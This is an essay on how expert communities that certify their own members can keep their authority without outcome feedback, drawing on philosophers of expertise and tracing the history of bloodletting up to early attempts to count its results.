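# Expert communities that certified themselves and lasted without outcome feedback

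## What it means for experts to certify themselves

Some communities of experts have kept their authority for decades or centuries even though nobody had shown that their judgments were accurate. Physicians bled patients to rebalance the four humours, astrologers read character and fortune from the positions of the planets, psychoanalysts interpreted dreams and slips of the tongue, and forensic dentists told courts whose teeth had left a mark on a victim's skin. In all four groups, the members decided among themselves who counted as competent. Philosophers and psychologists who study expertise ask how outsiders, or the members themselves, could tell such a group from one that knows its subject.

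A physician around 1800 held a medical degree awarded by older physicians, who had examined him on doctrines they themselves held. When he bled a man with a fever, the man's pulse slowed, he grew calm, and he was usually well again within two weeks. The family paid the bill and recommended the doctor to their neighbours. A colleague called in for a second opinion would have bled the man too. The slower pulse was a visible effect, meaning an immediate change that a practice produces but that may have no bearing on the outcome. None of these people had a count of how many similar men recovered without being bled.

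The doctor belongs to a self-certifying community, a group of experts whose members alone decide who is competent and what counts as good work. He lacks outcome feedback, which is information about whether a judgment or treatment turned out right that doesn't depend on the experts' own opinion.

Researchers who study decisions in the field also usually identify experts by asking their peers, as Kahneman and Klein note in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman and Klein require evidence that the peers' consensus reflects some objective success. For example, a fire captain counts as an expert when colleagues say that a fire would not have spread so far with him in charge, because the spread of a fire can be observed. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise include superior, reproducible performance in their account of expertise, and see a danger in any standard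 that considers only how people reason.

Agreement between experts is different from validity, which is whether their judgments are correct. Ten bathroom scales from one faulty batch can agree to the gram and all be two kilos off. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology distinguished agreement from validity in its 2016 report on forensic methods. Kaminar, a critic of the report writing for Texas prosecutors, quotes its requirement that studies show a method to be "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate". A method is repeatable if an examiner reaches the same answer twice and reproducible if two examiners reach the same answer, but neither result shows that the answer is accurate.

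Agreement among experts can be evidence that their judgments are valid. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Expert Interviews* (Dorussen, Lenz and Blavoukos 2005) argues this using Condorcet's jury theorem. If each expert is right more often than not, and they err independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. For example, if each has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. So agreement supports a group's claims when there is some reason to think its members are better than chance and reasonably independent, and that reason usually comes from outcome feedback.

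### Three ways to go without feedback

Sometimes nobody can observe the outcome. A therapist who traces a phobia to a forgotten event in infancy will rarely learn whether the event happened. An expert witness may hear that the jury convicted, but the jury relied partly on the expert's testimony, so the verdict is not an independent check on whether that testimony was right.

In other fields people see the outcome and never compare it with anything. In *Experts*, the paper that set the terms of the modern debate, Goldman (2001) observes that laypeople can watch a repairer or a doctor treat a faulty system and see it work again. He adds in brackets that it should recover "faster than untreated systems do". That condition is crucial because checking it requires a comparison group of similar cases handled without the method, to show what would have happened anyway. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning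 the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) gives an everyday example. New brake pads that work well show that a mechanic can fit brake pads, but they are poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing. To find that out, one would want a large sample of drivers randomly assigned to mechanics.

In other fields, somebody has compared the experts' judgments with outcomes, but the experts discount the results. In the Israeli army's psychological research unit, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training with field tests and an interview. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how the man would do in combat. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments had negligible validity. Kahneman accepted the figures but still felt just as sure about each new candidate, and he named this feeling the illusion of validity. A profession can go further and protect its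 method by blaming failures on the practitioner, the patient or changed circumstances.

A single community may be in all of these positions at different times, or in different parts of its work.

### What a novice can go on

Goldman asks how a layperson who lacks the time or ability to become an expert can reasonably choose between two rival experts. He lists five kinds of evidence the layperson could use. The right-hand column below shows how each applies to a community that certifies itself.

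| Evidence for the novice | Can the community supply it to itself? |
|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other | Yes, by training members to answer objections |
| Agreement from other experts | Yes |
| Appraisal by "meta-experts", including credentials | Yes, since members set the examinations |
| Signs of interest or bias | In part: members differ in their interests, but a bias they all share does not show up as a difference |
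| Track records: past judgments scored against what happened | No, unless people outside can check the outcomes |

On Goldman's account, credentials provide much the same evidence as agreement among experts, because a diploma shows that its holder agrees with the examiners. Established authorities pass a trainee who has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and who believes what they take to be the basic facts.

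Goldman uses probability to work out how much such agreement should count. Suppose expert X believes a claim H. The weight of X's belief is the probability that X would believe H if H were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if H were false. When a second expert, Y, agrees, we multiply that weight by a second ratio, which is the probability that Y would agree with X if H were true divided by the probability that Y would agree if H were false. If Y is equally likely to agree either way, the second ratio is 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. This is true even if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

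Suppose, for illustration, that each expert accepts true claims 70% of the time and false ones 30% of the time, and that a novice starts at even odds on whether a claim is true. One endorsement raises his confidence in the claim to 70%, and three independent endorsements raise it to about 93%. If the other experts only echo the first, his confidence stays at 70% no matter how many of them there are.

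Someone who trained under X may still judge X's views independently. Goldman allows that Y may listen to X's reasons, look for objections X never considered, and end up agreeing. Y's opinion then carries weight, because Y would have rejected some of X's mistakes. If a self-certifying community would not have qualified a candidate who came to think its central method mistaken, the number of qualified people who endorse the method is almost no evidence for it.

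Experts' interests are easier for a novice to see, at least when they differ. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies paid for. That comparison worked because some of the researchers had no stake. No such comparison is possible where every practitioner earns a living from the same method.

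Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Laypeople can sometimes check a claim later that they can't assess today. For example, only an astronomer can say now that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. Once outsiders have verified a few experts in this way, they can reasonably extend trust to the people those experts train and recommend. In a healthy field, this is what justifies self-certification. But a chain of recommendations can also run for generations from people nobody verified, and later outsiders can't tell the two kinds of chain apart from the recommendations alone.

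Levy thinks even this is too hopeful. People already need to know a field to judge whether its consensus is suitably independent or whether a past success was relevant. In his view, they use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust they already have, and each side of a dispute trusts its own credentials. He adds that disputes tend not to persist where a track record is easy to read, since people would have settled them by now. That last step seems too quick, because a readable record can go unexamined for a very long time. Whether a patient lived or died is about as clear as an outcome can be, yet physicians bled patients for many centuries before anyone made careful comparisons.

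### Cognitive islands

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* distinguishes fields that have an outside test of success from fields that don't. In what he calls obvious fields, such as axe-throwing and aeronautical engineering, ordinary adults can tell success from failure. A passenger who can't follow the engineers' calculations still knows that planes rarely crash. In subtle fields, it takes expertise to see whether the work is any good. To most people, a fine proof in number theory looks the same as gibberish.

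Outsiders can often judge a subtle field through other fields that depend on it. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and everyone can see whether reactors and bombs work. A field that is both subtle and isolated has no such link. Nguyen calls it a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise other experts. He thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics.

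The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral expertise is useless to the people who want it, because only non-experts need moral advice and they cannot tell who is competent to give it. Nguyen replies that Cholbi treats expertise as all or nothing, when real people are partly competent and can use that competence to find help. A person may have a friend who reliably reaches the same conclusions in minutes instead of weeks, and can defer to her in an emergency. Someone with a blind spot about one kind of question can trust a friend whose judgment has proved sound on questions they both judge well.

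A harder worry is that people on an island can rate others only by agreement with themselves, and so could never recognise a superior. In response, Nguyen describes an adviser who keeps producing arguments that his student, on reflection, finds better than the student's own. The student ends up agreeing, but he also notices that the adviser got there first, which gives him a reason to rank the adviser above himself. According to Nguyen, an island cannot have a public licence, a way of picking out experts that people with different starting views would all accept.

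All these ways of finding an expert draw on the seeker's own judgment, and that is where the danger lies. Nguyen gives three conditions for what he calls a runaway echo chamber:

1. People rely on other experts to check and strengthen their own beliefs.
2. They choose those experts by using their own beliefs and abilities.
3. Nothing independent of those abilities would reveal a failure, whether individual or collective.

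Someone with mostly sound judgment will pick good advisers and improve, but someone whose judgment is badly off will pick bad advisers, find that they agree with him, and grow more confident. He does this without laziness or malice. He has consulted others, weighed their reasons and corrected himself where they persuaded him, as a conscientious person would. When people with similar flaws in judgment find one another, their separate echo chambers merge into a shared one.

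Strictly speaking, the four communities were mostly not on islands. A patient dies or recovers, a prediction comes true or fails, and a researcher can show a dentist a bite whose maker is known. Nguyen calls the in-between case a cognitive swamp, where tests exist but are so difficult or obscure that the field works like an island for a while. His example is high finance before the mortgage crash. His third condition then holds in practice, because nobody runs the check or the members do not accept its result. Their refusal to accept it needs further explanation.

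### Rational echo chambers

Hales (2025), in *How to Build an Epistemic Echo Chamber*, offers a model of how echo chambers form that also requires no vice. He compares echo chambers to traffic jams that form without an accident or bad driving. First, the group amplifies its members' beliefs, turning a mild leaning among most of them into a firm group verdict. It then reflects that verdict back, and members who trust the group become surer. Then the process repeats.

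In Hales's worked example, 100 people each give a claim a 55.2% chance of being true. He says that, by the jury theorem, the group is then 80% sure. Members learn this and move up to 56.5%, which makes the group 90% sure, and so on towards certainty. (The binomial formula gives about 83% and 89% for a strict majority, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Members of the group also become closed-minded in this model. A person who is 51% confident will listen to a critic, but one who is 99.99% confident sees little point in it. That would explain why members can dismiss a failed test without feeling that they are evading it.

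Hales's claim that all this is rational is doubtful. The 83% is the chance that most of the 100 will vote for the claim. It equals the chance that the claim is true only if each member is independently right 55.2% of the time, and Hales openly drops the assumptions of independence and competence. He anticipates the complaint that members are recycling old evidence, and answers partly with Robert Aumann's agreement theorem. It holds that two reasoners with the same starting probabilities must end up with the same estimate if each knows the other's current estimate and knows that the other knows. But the theorem doesn't imply that the shared estimate will be higher. And by Goldman's calculation, if a member grows surer only because the group did, that added confidence gives nobody else a reason to become surer. Hales's model is more convincing as a description of what decent, trusting people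 do. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s support that description, since about a third of his subjects went along with a majority that called obviously unequal lines equal.

### Limits of the idea, and the choice of cases

Every learned profession largely certifies itself. Nguyen reports the philosopher Elijah Millgram's observation that a university dean cannot judge a job candidate outside the dean's own field and has to ask the department. Aeronautical engineers also license one another, which is no cause for concern because their planes stay up. Self-certification alone is therefore no evidence that a community is wrong. A community without outcome feedback may also be right, but outsiders have weak grounds for thinking so. On Hales's account, climate scientists who ignore deniers are in an echo chamber that strengthens their hold on the truth. From the inside, good and bad echo chambers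 have the same structure.

The four communities are useful cases because they differ in so many other ways. Humoral medicine lasted about two thousand years and bite-mark testimony a few decades. Patients, paying clients and judges relied on these experts, for results ranging from death to self-understanding. In each case, somebody also eventually ran tests and published the results, so the experts' confidence can be compared with evidence.

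That last reason biases the sample. Anyone who picks these four already knows that the tests went badly, or in the case of psychoanalysis came very late, and the sample leaves out communities that certified themselves for just as long and turned out to be right. The choice of experts has misled researchers before. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) traced a long disagreement about whether experts are any good to a difference in the fields studied, with one set of researchers mostly studying fields like clinical psychology and the other fields like physics. Four known failures can show how a community without feedback keeps going, but not how often such communities are wrong.

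## Humoral medicine and bloodletting: how the practice kept its authority

The central idea of humoral medicine appears in *On the Nature of Man*, a Greek treatise from around 400 BC that Aristotle credited to Polybus, the son-in-law of Hippocrates. In this account the body contains four fluids, or humours: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. A person is well when the four are in proportion and properly mixed, and falls ill when one runs short, builds up or separates from the rest. Galen, a Greek physician who served Roman emperors in the second century AD, built the idea into a complete system of medicine. In the mature system, each humour had its own qualities, season and temperament.

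| Humour | Qualities | Season | Temperament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | Hot and wet | Spring | Sanguine |
| Yellow bile | Hot and dry | Summer | Choleric |
| Black bile | Cold and dry | Autumn | Melancholic |
| Phlegm | Cold and wet | Winter | Phlegmatic |

Physicians treated a complaint with its opposite. They prescribed warm, dry food for a cold, wet complaint, and for a fever they cooled the patient and drew off blood. They judged which humour was out of balance from the patient's pulse, urine and skin colour, allowing for age, habits and the time of year. A purge or a bleeding removed fluid at once, while a change of diet took time. Galen thought blood was the dominant humour and the one that most needed control.

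Galen also specified how much blood to take, based on the patient's age and constitution, the season, the weather and the place. Physicians matched veins to organs, so they opened a vein in the right hand for the liver and one in the left for the spleen. Medieval bleeding charts marked the cutting points on a drawing of the body and linked them to the planets and the zodiac. Physicians took more blood when the illness was worse, and many stopped only when the patient began to faint. University-trained physicians usually ordered the bleeding and left a barber-surgeon to open the vein.

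### Reasons to bleed almost anyone

Nobody could measure a humour, so physicians had to infer the state of the fluids from symptoms, and very different inferences could lead to the same treatment. According to the Wellcome Collection, a museum of medicine in London, some patients were bled because they were thought to have too much blood. Others were bled for poor circulation, which people blamed on stagnant blood that had to come out before the rest could flow.

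Doctors could also take either a weak or a strong pulse as a reason to bleed. *När kroppen slöt sig och blev fast* (roughly, "When the body closed and became solid"; Drakman, 2018) opens with a Swedish farmer, Carl Lindgren, who was bleeding to death in 1845 after a neighbour sank an axe into his head. The doctor felt his pulse, could barely detect it and immediately opened a vein. He looked at the wound only after the pulse had risen. Half a century earlier, the American physician Benjamin Rush had told his patients to lose blood if the pulse was full or tense, and to lose more if it stayed that way.

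A good result could then count in favour of almost any amount of bleeding. In 1824 a French sergeant fainted from loss of blood after a stab wound to the chest. His doctors bled him on arrival to prevent inflammation and continued for weeks, taking about 4.8 litres in addition to what the leeches drew. He survived, and his physician wrote that the bleeding had saved his life, but if he had died, the wound would have explained his death.

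### Physicians examined by physicians

From the thirteenth century onwards, the most respected doctors in Europe held university degrees. They studied Hippocrates and Galen in Latin translation, along with the *Canon*, a textbook of Greek medicine by the eleventh-century Persian physician Avicenna. According to *Medicine before Science* (French, 2003), this training took about as long as a doctor's does now. A graduate was called "learned" because he had mastered the ancients and "rational" because he could argue from them.

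French thinks that historians can't measure how many patients these physicians cured, and that the physicians' contemporaries judged them on other grounds. In his view, physicians helped create the expectations of patients, town councils and kings, which made those expectations easier to meet. He doesn't accuse them of cynicism, since a physician could sincerely believe that learning made him effective while profiting from other people's belief in it.

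In London, a licensing body with the power to punish reinforced the authority of the degree. Henry VIII founded the College of Physicians in 1518, and it came to control practice in the city and for seven miles around. The Royal College of Physicians' *Annals index 1518-1608* (2023) summarises the cases in its early minutes. In 1608 the College examined Robert Allot, who already had a Cambridge medical degree, and found him "insufficiently practiced in the reading of Galen". The censors, who examined candidates and punished offenders, advised him to read Galen more diligently.

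Another Cambridge graduate, Thomas Bonham, failed the examination three times and ignored repeated summonses. In November 1606 he arrived with a lawyer and argued that a man with a Cambridge degree need not treat the College's authority as absolute. The College sent him to prison. Bonham sued, and in 1610 the Court of Common Pleas found in his favour. Its chief justice, Edward Coke, objected that the censors were judging a dispute to which they were a party, and that the College kept part of the fines. Coke fairly described the problem with self-certification, but the College went on licensing physicians.

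The College paid some attention to what happened to patients. Its censors heard widows and parents describe deaths after violent purges, and they probably protected Londoners from some dangerous people, such as Paul Buck, a goldsmith who claimed to know the cure for every disease but couldn't answer basic medical questions. But the College took little interest in cures. When Richard Briggs told the censors in 1602 that he had practised for seven years and cured many people, they imprisoned him until he promised to stop. His claim may have been worthless, but the College had no count of its own members' cures to compare it with.

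John Geynes, an Oxford doctor of medicine, said in public that Galen had made mistakes. British History Online's *GEYNES, John* (2004) reproduces the College of Physicians' minutes on the case. In December 1559 the College gave him a month to produce his evidence in writing. He refused to appear until the sheriffs threatened him with jail. In the autumn of 1560 he brought 22 written charges against Galen. The Fellows debated them with him on 30 October and 4 and 5 November and found no error in Galen. Geynes signed a statement that Galen had made no mistakes on the points in dispute, and ten days later the College made him a Fellow.

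*John Geynes* (Munk, 1878) prints the recantation, a list of faults in reading, in the original Latin. Geynes confessed that he had not compared Galen's passages carefully enough, grasped their meaning or quoted them faithfully, and that he had shown too little reverence. Neither side seems to have proposed looking at patients. The College then elected him censor, and he held that office from 1561 until he died of plague in 1563. By Goldman's reasoning about agreement, his signature was no evidence for Galen, because the College had made signing a condition of settling the dispute.

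The College did not make every dissenter recant. In 1584 the physician Thomas Moffet challenged it in print on behalf of the followers of Paracelsus, a Swiss doctor who rejected the humours in favour of chemical remedies. Moffet's attack is the subject of *Sleepers awake*. The College admitted him as a Fellow in 1588, so by then it could tolerate some disagreement about theory from a man with the right education.

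### Which arm to bleed

Physicians also quarrelled among themselves, sometimes for decades. The best-known quarrel was over how to bleed patients with pleurisy, a fever with a stabbing pain in the side. Medieval doctors, following Arabic authors, took a little blood from the arm on the opposite side. In Paris around 1515, Pierre Brissot argued for taking plenty of blood from the same side as the pain. He claimed that Hippocrates and Galen had taught this and that later writers had corrupted their advice.

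Brissot moved to Portugal, fell out with the king's physician over which arm to bleed, and died in 1522. His friends published his defence three years later. The University of Salamanca is said to have ruled for him, and his opponents are said to have complained to the Emperor Charles V that his doctrine was as dangerous as Luther's. In 1539 the anatomist Andreas Vesalius used evidence from dissection to recommend bleeding the right arm in most cases, whichever side hurt, because the vein that drains the ribs joins the main vein to the heart on the right.

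Brissot reportedly mentioned patients who had recovered under his method during an epidemic in Paris, but he had no count of similar patients bled from the other arm. The dispute over which arm to bleed came no closer to a test than this. Doctors already knew enough to use each method on alternate patients and compare the deaths, but they relied on books and, later, the structure of the veins.

William Harvey showed in 1628 that blood circulates. This removed most of the point of arguing over which arm to bleed, since both arms draw on the same supply, but Harvey went on bleeding his patients. French notes that publishers were still bringing out Galen's works a century after Harvey had convinced some doctors that Galen's theory was untenable.

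### What the people at the bedside saw

Losing half a litre of blood or more in a few minutes visibly changes a patient. His blood pressure drops and the pulse at his wrist feels softer. If he comes close to fainting, his heart slows, his skin turns pale, cool and damp, and his muscles go slack. Afterwards he may sleep. To a family that had watched him toss about, flushed and delirious, these changes looked like the fever subsiding.

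Doctors defined fevers largely by signs such as pulse and temperature. Warner (1980), in *Therapeutic explanation and the Edinburgh bloodletting controversy*, describes how doctors in early nineteenth-century Scotland distinguished typhus from relapsing fever. Typhus left patients weak. Relapsing fever brought a hard, fast pulse, a high temperature and delirium, and doctors classed it as highly inflammatory. If a hard pulse helps define a fever as inflammatory, softening the pulse looks very much like treating the fever.

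Rosenberg (1977), in *The Therapeutic Revolution*, argued that American medical treatment around 1800 "worked" in the sense that it produced the effects doctors predicted, in front of the patient's family. Doctors and patients shared a picture of the body as a system of intake and outflow that had to stay in balance, and the usual remedies visibly acted on that system. Purges emptied the bowels, emetics caused vomiting, opium dulled pain, and bleeding changed the pulse.

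Rosenberg's account explains why sensible doctors and patients were satisfied with bleeding, without assuming that anyone lied. Some historians have suggested that nineteenth-century doctors knew bleeding was useless and continued it to comfort patients and collect fees. Drakman rejects this for Sweden, where doctors bled themselves when they fell ill.

A doctor who bled patients every day got fast, regular feedback. It taught him to predict how a pulse would respond to the loss of ten ounces of blood, but not which patients would survive.

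### Benjamin Rush and William Cobbett

Yellow fever reached Philadelphia in the late summer of 1793 and killed about 5,000 people, roughly a tenth of the population. Rush, a signer of the Declaration of Independence and one of the country's best-known physicians, stayed when others fled and treated thousands of patients. *Experiment versus Authority* (Thomas, 1969) quotes his instructions, which were to give the patient a purging powder every six hours until it had produced four or five large evacuations. If the pulse was then full or tense, the patient was to lose eight or ten ounces of blood (about a quarter of a litre), and more if the tension continued. If the pulse became weak, he was to have wine, laudanum and bark, the source of quinine.

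Rush had started by taking small amounts. He wrote that the "appearance of the blood, and its effects upon the system, satisfied" him that bleeding was safe and effective. On 10 September he thanked God in his notebook that he had lost none of the hundred patients he had visited or prescribed for that day. This figure covers a single day, in a disease that often took a week or more to kill, and Rush had no figure for patients who had not been bled. He lost his sister and three of his apprentices to the fever, and he took his own treatment when he caught it himself.

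According to Thomas, attacks from other doctors only made Rush more assertive, and Rush doesn't seem to have thought of testing his theory. A model for such a test already existed. In 1747 James Lind, a naval surgeon who had studied at Edinburgh as Rush later did, took twelve sailors with scurvy, as alike as he could find, gave them all the same basic diet, and treated each pair with a different remedy. After six days one of the two who had eaten oranges and lemons was fit for duty, and the other had recovered better than any of the remaining ten. Thomas grants that Lind had the easier job, since a ship is simpler to control than a panicking city. The Royal Navy still took some forty years to order fruit juice for its crews, so even a good comparison did not persuade people quickly.

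Rush's most damaging critic was William Cobbett, an English journalist who ran a Philadelphia newspaper under the name Peter Porcupine. When yellow fever came back in 1797, Cobbett ridiculed Rush's bleeding of patients and called him a quack. Rush sued for libel, and on 14 December 1799 a jury awarded him $5,000, a ruinous sum at the time. George Washington died the same day of a throat infection, after his doctors had taken more than two litres of his blood.

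From New York, Cobbett answered with a periodical called *The Rush-Light*, in which he used Philadelphia's burial figures for 1793 to argue that deaths had risen after Rush announced his cure. The argument was weak, because deaths climb in the early weeks of any epidemic, whatever the doctors do. But Cobbett was at least using outcomes that Rush had not selected. The jury had only had to decide whether Cobbett had damaged Rush's reputation. Its verdict made it expensive to criticize an eminent physician, but did not settle whether Rush's patients did better than others.

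### Bleeding without colleges

*Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting* (Miton, Claidière and Mercier, 2015) tested three explanations for why bleeding spread: it helped patients, prestigious sources such as the ancient physicians defended it, or the idea itself appeals to human minds. If the second is right, the authority of Europe's universities and colleges might be enough to explain why bleeding lasted.

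A search of the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, found therapeutic bloodletting in 60 cultures, on every inhabited continent. Because neighbouring cultures may have copied one another, the study also checked a sample with only one culture from each of 60 regions, and found bloodletting in 15 of them. Healers bled people for different complaints, with different tools and methods, and most had no connection with Galen, but some beliefs recurred. In ten of the 14 cultures with detailed descriptions, people spoke of getting rid of "bad blood". In 11 of the 14 cultures where an observer had noted the site of the cut, healers at least sometimes cut where the trouble was, for instance on the forehead for a headache.

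Miton and colleagues then ran three experiments in the United States, where people no longer bleed the sick. They used transmission chains, in which each person retells a story to the next. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies. When the cut in a story was far from the pain, people tended to move it closer, and they moved a nearby cut away much less often. In the last experiment, a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting.

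These results are strong evidence against the idea that prestige alone made bleeding popular. They are weaker evidence about why European medicine kept it for two thousand years. Retelling a story about a treatment is much easier than submitting to it, and American participants may have half-remembered bloodletting from school. The practice was also absent, or at least unrecorded, in 45 of the 60 regions, so its appeal doesn't guarantee that a society will adopt it.

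In the data, Europe is also the only continent where bleeding away from the painful spot was more common than bleeding at it. This seems to be a result of learned doctrine, since medieval physicians used vein charts and rules about opposite arms that moved the cut away from where people naturally expect it. Prestige and institutions probably explain the form and amount of bleeding in Europe and the penalties for practising without a licence, but they explain much less of why patients found bleeding plausible to begin with.

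A newer experiment tests whether an appealing method can survive when people see its results. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 480 participants to feed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow or red nutrients, which cost 2, 6 and 10 units each. The best solution was one blue nutrient per plant. Participants had six tries, saw a somewhat noisy score after each one, and then wrote advice for the next group. Each chain of advice ran for four generations of three people.

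Half of the participants saw only grey plants. Their scores rose by about 17 points per generation, while their costs fell. The other half saw coloured plants, and many of them matched nutrients to the colour of the flowers, mixing red and blue for a purple flower. This cost about five times as much as the best solution. Scores in the colour group rose by less than 3 points per generation, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between the two groups' score trends was only modestly significant (p = 0.036), but the difference in cost was much clearer.

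The participants with coloured plants paid attention to results, choosing the highest-scoring adviser 78% of the time, against 72% in the grey condition. But they tried fewer different solutions, so the scores they compared came mostly from versions of the same idea. Doctors who bled nearly every serious case could likewise compare one way of bleeding with another, but seldom saw what happened without it. Four generations of a computer game are very different from two millennia of medicine, but the experiment shows that people can sincerely attend to results and still keep a bad method.

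### Balance, flow and a quiet end

Drakman found that Swedish provincial doctors did not use the words "equilibrium" or "balance" about the humours when they reported on their own cases, although modern summaries usually say that doctors bled patients to restore that balance. She studied 8,807 annual reports that about 2,500 of these doctors, who worked for the state in mostly rural districts, sent to the National Board of Health between 1820 and 1900. "Equilibrium" never appeared, and "balance" appeared twice, both times about bookkeeping. The doctors also almost never discussed how much fluid they had removed, which is odd if they were trying to correct the proportions of the humours.

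Physicians who bled patients wrote about blockage. They bled for swellings and fevers, which they took as signs that something had stopped moving, and opened a vein in a paralysed arm to restart the circulation. They rubbed the skin and applied wet compresses for the same purpose, although these removed no fluid. They believed stagnant water made a district unhealthy just as stagnant blood made a body ill, so they saw draining a swamp and bleeding a patient as much the same operation. Drakman's *The Open Body Closed* describes the aim of bleeding in this period as restoring regular flow in a hydraulic model of the body.

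Her finding covers one country and the last decades of the practice, so it doesn't settle what Galen's contemporaries were doing. It does suggest that bleeding outlived its original justification, since Swedish doctors still bled patients after they had largely stopped talking about the humours. A doctor who aims to restore flow can also more easily decide that he has succeeded, because he can observe a returning pulse or a shrinking swelling but not the proportions of four fluids.

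Doctors who doubted bloodletting mostly questioned particular uses of it. The British physician Marshall Hall warned in 1836 that no kind of bleeding was "more replete with danger" than bleeding healthy people as a precaution, but he still recommended it for some illnesses (quoted in the magazine *Distillations*). Swedish doctors gave up bloodletting between about 1840 and 1870. Drakman found no debate about it in the indexes of the two main Swedish medical journals or in the whole archive of the provincial doctors' society. Carter (2012) studied the decline in Europe more widely in *The Decline of Therapeutic Bloodletting and the Collapse of Traditional Medicine*, and also found that doctors dropped the practice within about a generation with hardly any discussion, apart from a dispute in Edinburgh.

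Most doctors had already stopped bloodletting when bacteriology took off in the late 1870s, although historians often credit the discovery of bacteria for the decline. Drakman attributes it to a change in how doctors pictured the body. They had thought of it as open, with fluids and influences constantly passing in and out. From the 1860s they increasingly saw it as closed and having to defend its borders, which made losing blood simply a loss. Between 1868 and 1878 Swedish doctors gave patients ten transfusions of lamb's blood, choosing lambs partly because they thought it wrong to take blood from healthy people.

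Drakman concedes that she has described this change but not found its cause. She also argues that nobody had disproved bloodletting before doctors abandoned it, although by the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis had published counts of patients bled early and late in their illness.

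## Bloodletting put to the count: Louis, Hamilton and the Edinburgh dispute

Almost two centuries before Louis published his figures, the Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont proposed to settle the argument about bleeding by counting deaths. He rejected the humours and treated fevers with chemical remedies. In *Ortus medicinæ* ("The dawn of medicine"), he challenged the orthodox doctors to a contest. The two sides would take 200 or 500 poor people with fevers or pleurisy from hospitals and army camps, divide them into two groups, and cast lots for who got which group. Van Helmont would not bleed his patients or noticeably purge them, and his opponents could treat theirs as they liked. Then "we shall see how many funerals each of us will have". Each side would stake 300 florins, and van Helmont promised to adopt his opponents' doctrine if he lost.

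Van Helmont's son published the challenge in 1648, more than three years after his father died. Donaldson, who translated it for the James Lind Library, an online archive on the history of medical testing, examines the wording in *A challenge to Galenic medical theory and practice*. The Latin doesn't make clear whether van Helmont wanted one draw to assign two ready-made halves or a separate draw for each patient. A single draw would stop either side from picking the healthier half but wouldn't make the halves alike. Van Helmont also set no date for counting the funerals, and Donaldson allows that he may have seen the lots as a way of leaving the verdict to God. The contest would have compared van Helmont's secret remedies with bleeding and purging together, so it could not have isolated the effect of bleeding.

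Van Helmont saw the problem with physicians vouching for one another. He complained that a prince could never get a competent doctor, because each one recommended his own successor. He wrote that doctors should establish their credentials by counting funerals.

Nobody took up the challenge. Donaldson reasons that van Helmont would have boasted if he had won, and could hardly have printed the challenge without regret if he had lost. He suspects the challenge was a rhetorical device from the start.

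George Starkey, a Harvard-educated chemist practising in London, issued a more careful version in 1658. According to the James Lind Library's *George Starkey's 1658 challenge to Galenists to compare their treatment results*, he wanted the patients in groups of ten. One side would split each ten into two fives and the other would choose a five, and they would take turns splitting. Starkey set time limits for a cure, such as four days for a continual fever, and offered to pay twice as much for each failure as he would earn for each success. The historian William Newman points out that the College of Physicians had little to gain by answering him. Donaldson adds that Galen's followers thought treatments should be judged by arguing from theory, not by tallying patients.

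The chemists also protected their own method. Starkey died in the plague of 1665 despite taking a remedy they considered infallible, and a friend published an explanation of his death that did not blame the remedy.

### Hamilton's soldiers

In 1816 Alexander Lesassier Hamilton, a British army surgeon, described a comparison of this kind that he had taken part in. His account appeared in *Dissertatio Medica Inauguralis De Synocho Castrensi*, his Latin thesis for an Edinburgh medical degree. He had served with the Portuguese army in the Peninsular War, the campaign against Napoleon's forces in Spain and Portugal. He wrote that three surgeons had admitted 366 soldiers with fever in rotation, so that each treated a third of them, and that the men received as nearly as possible the same care and comforts.

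| Surgeon | Used bleeding | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | No | 122 | 2 (1.6%) |
| Hamilton | No | 122 | 4 (3.3%) |
| Unnamed | Yes | 122 | 35 (28.7%) |

If treatment had made no difference, each surgeon should have lost about 14 of the 41 men who died. The probability that a particular surgeon would have 35 or more of those deaths by chance is far less than one in a billion. Either bleeding killed these soldiers, the third surgeon differed from his colleagues in some other deadly way, or the figures are false.

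The report had no visible effect in Edinburgh. A fever epidemic began there in the autumn of 1817, and within a few months doctors were bleeding almost every fever patient. The thesis was in print, but it was written in Latin and the comparison came at the very end. Iain Milne and Iain Chalmers describe for the James Lind Library how it came to light. Hamilton's wife sued him for divorce, and in the 1830s her solicitor left a trunk of his diaries and papers with the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh. It stayed untouched until the College's archivist, Joy Pitman, catalogued the contents in 1987.

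The historian Lisa Rosner then wrote Hamilton's biography, *The Most Beautiful Man in Existence* (Penn Press), from the papers and concluded that the trial was "almost certainly a fabrication". His very detailed diaries never mention it. He was also dishonest in private life. The papers record numerous affairs and angry creditors, and the publisher's summary of the biography calls him a "shameless opportunist".

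Milne and Chalmers see no strong reason to disbelieve Hamilton. Anderson was a real surgeon who served in the war. Hamilton kept obsessive records of each patient's name, age, disease, diet and treatment, and demanded returns from his hospitals by seven every morning. The army publicly commended his hospital administration. But his record-keeping also makes it harder to explain why his diaries don't mention the trial, since he would probably have noted that a colleague had lost 35 soldiers with the standard treatment.

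The figures are therefore poor evidence about bleeding, but better evidence about the medical culture of 1816. As Milne and Chalmers remark, even if Hamilton made the figures up, he must have expected alternate admission and equal care to impress his examiners. Nobody in Edinburgh seems to have asked him for his case books or tried the same method in the next epidemic, though they could have.

### Louis's seventy-seven patients

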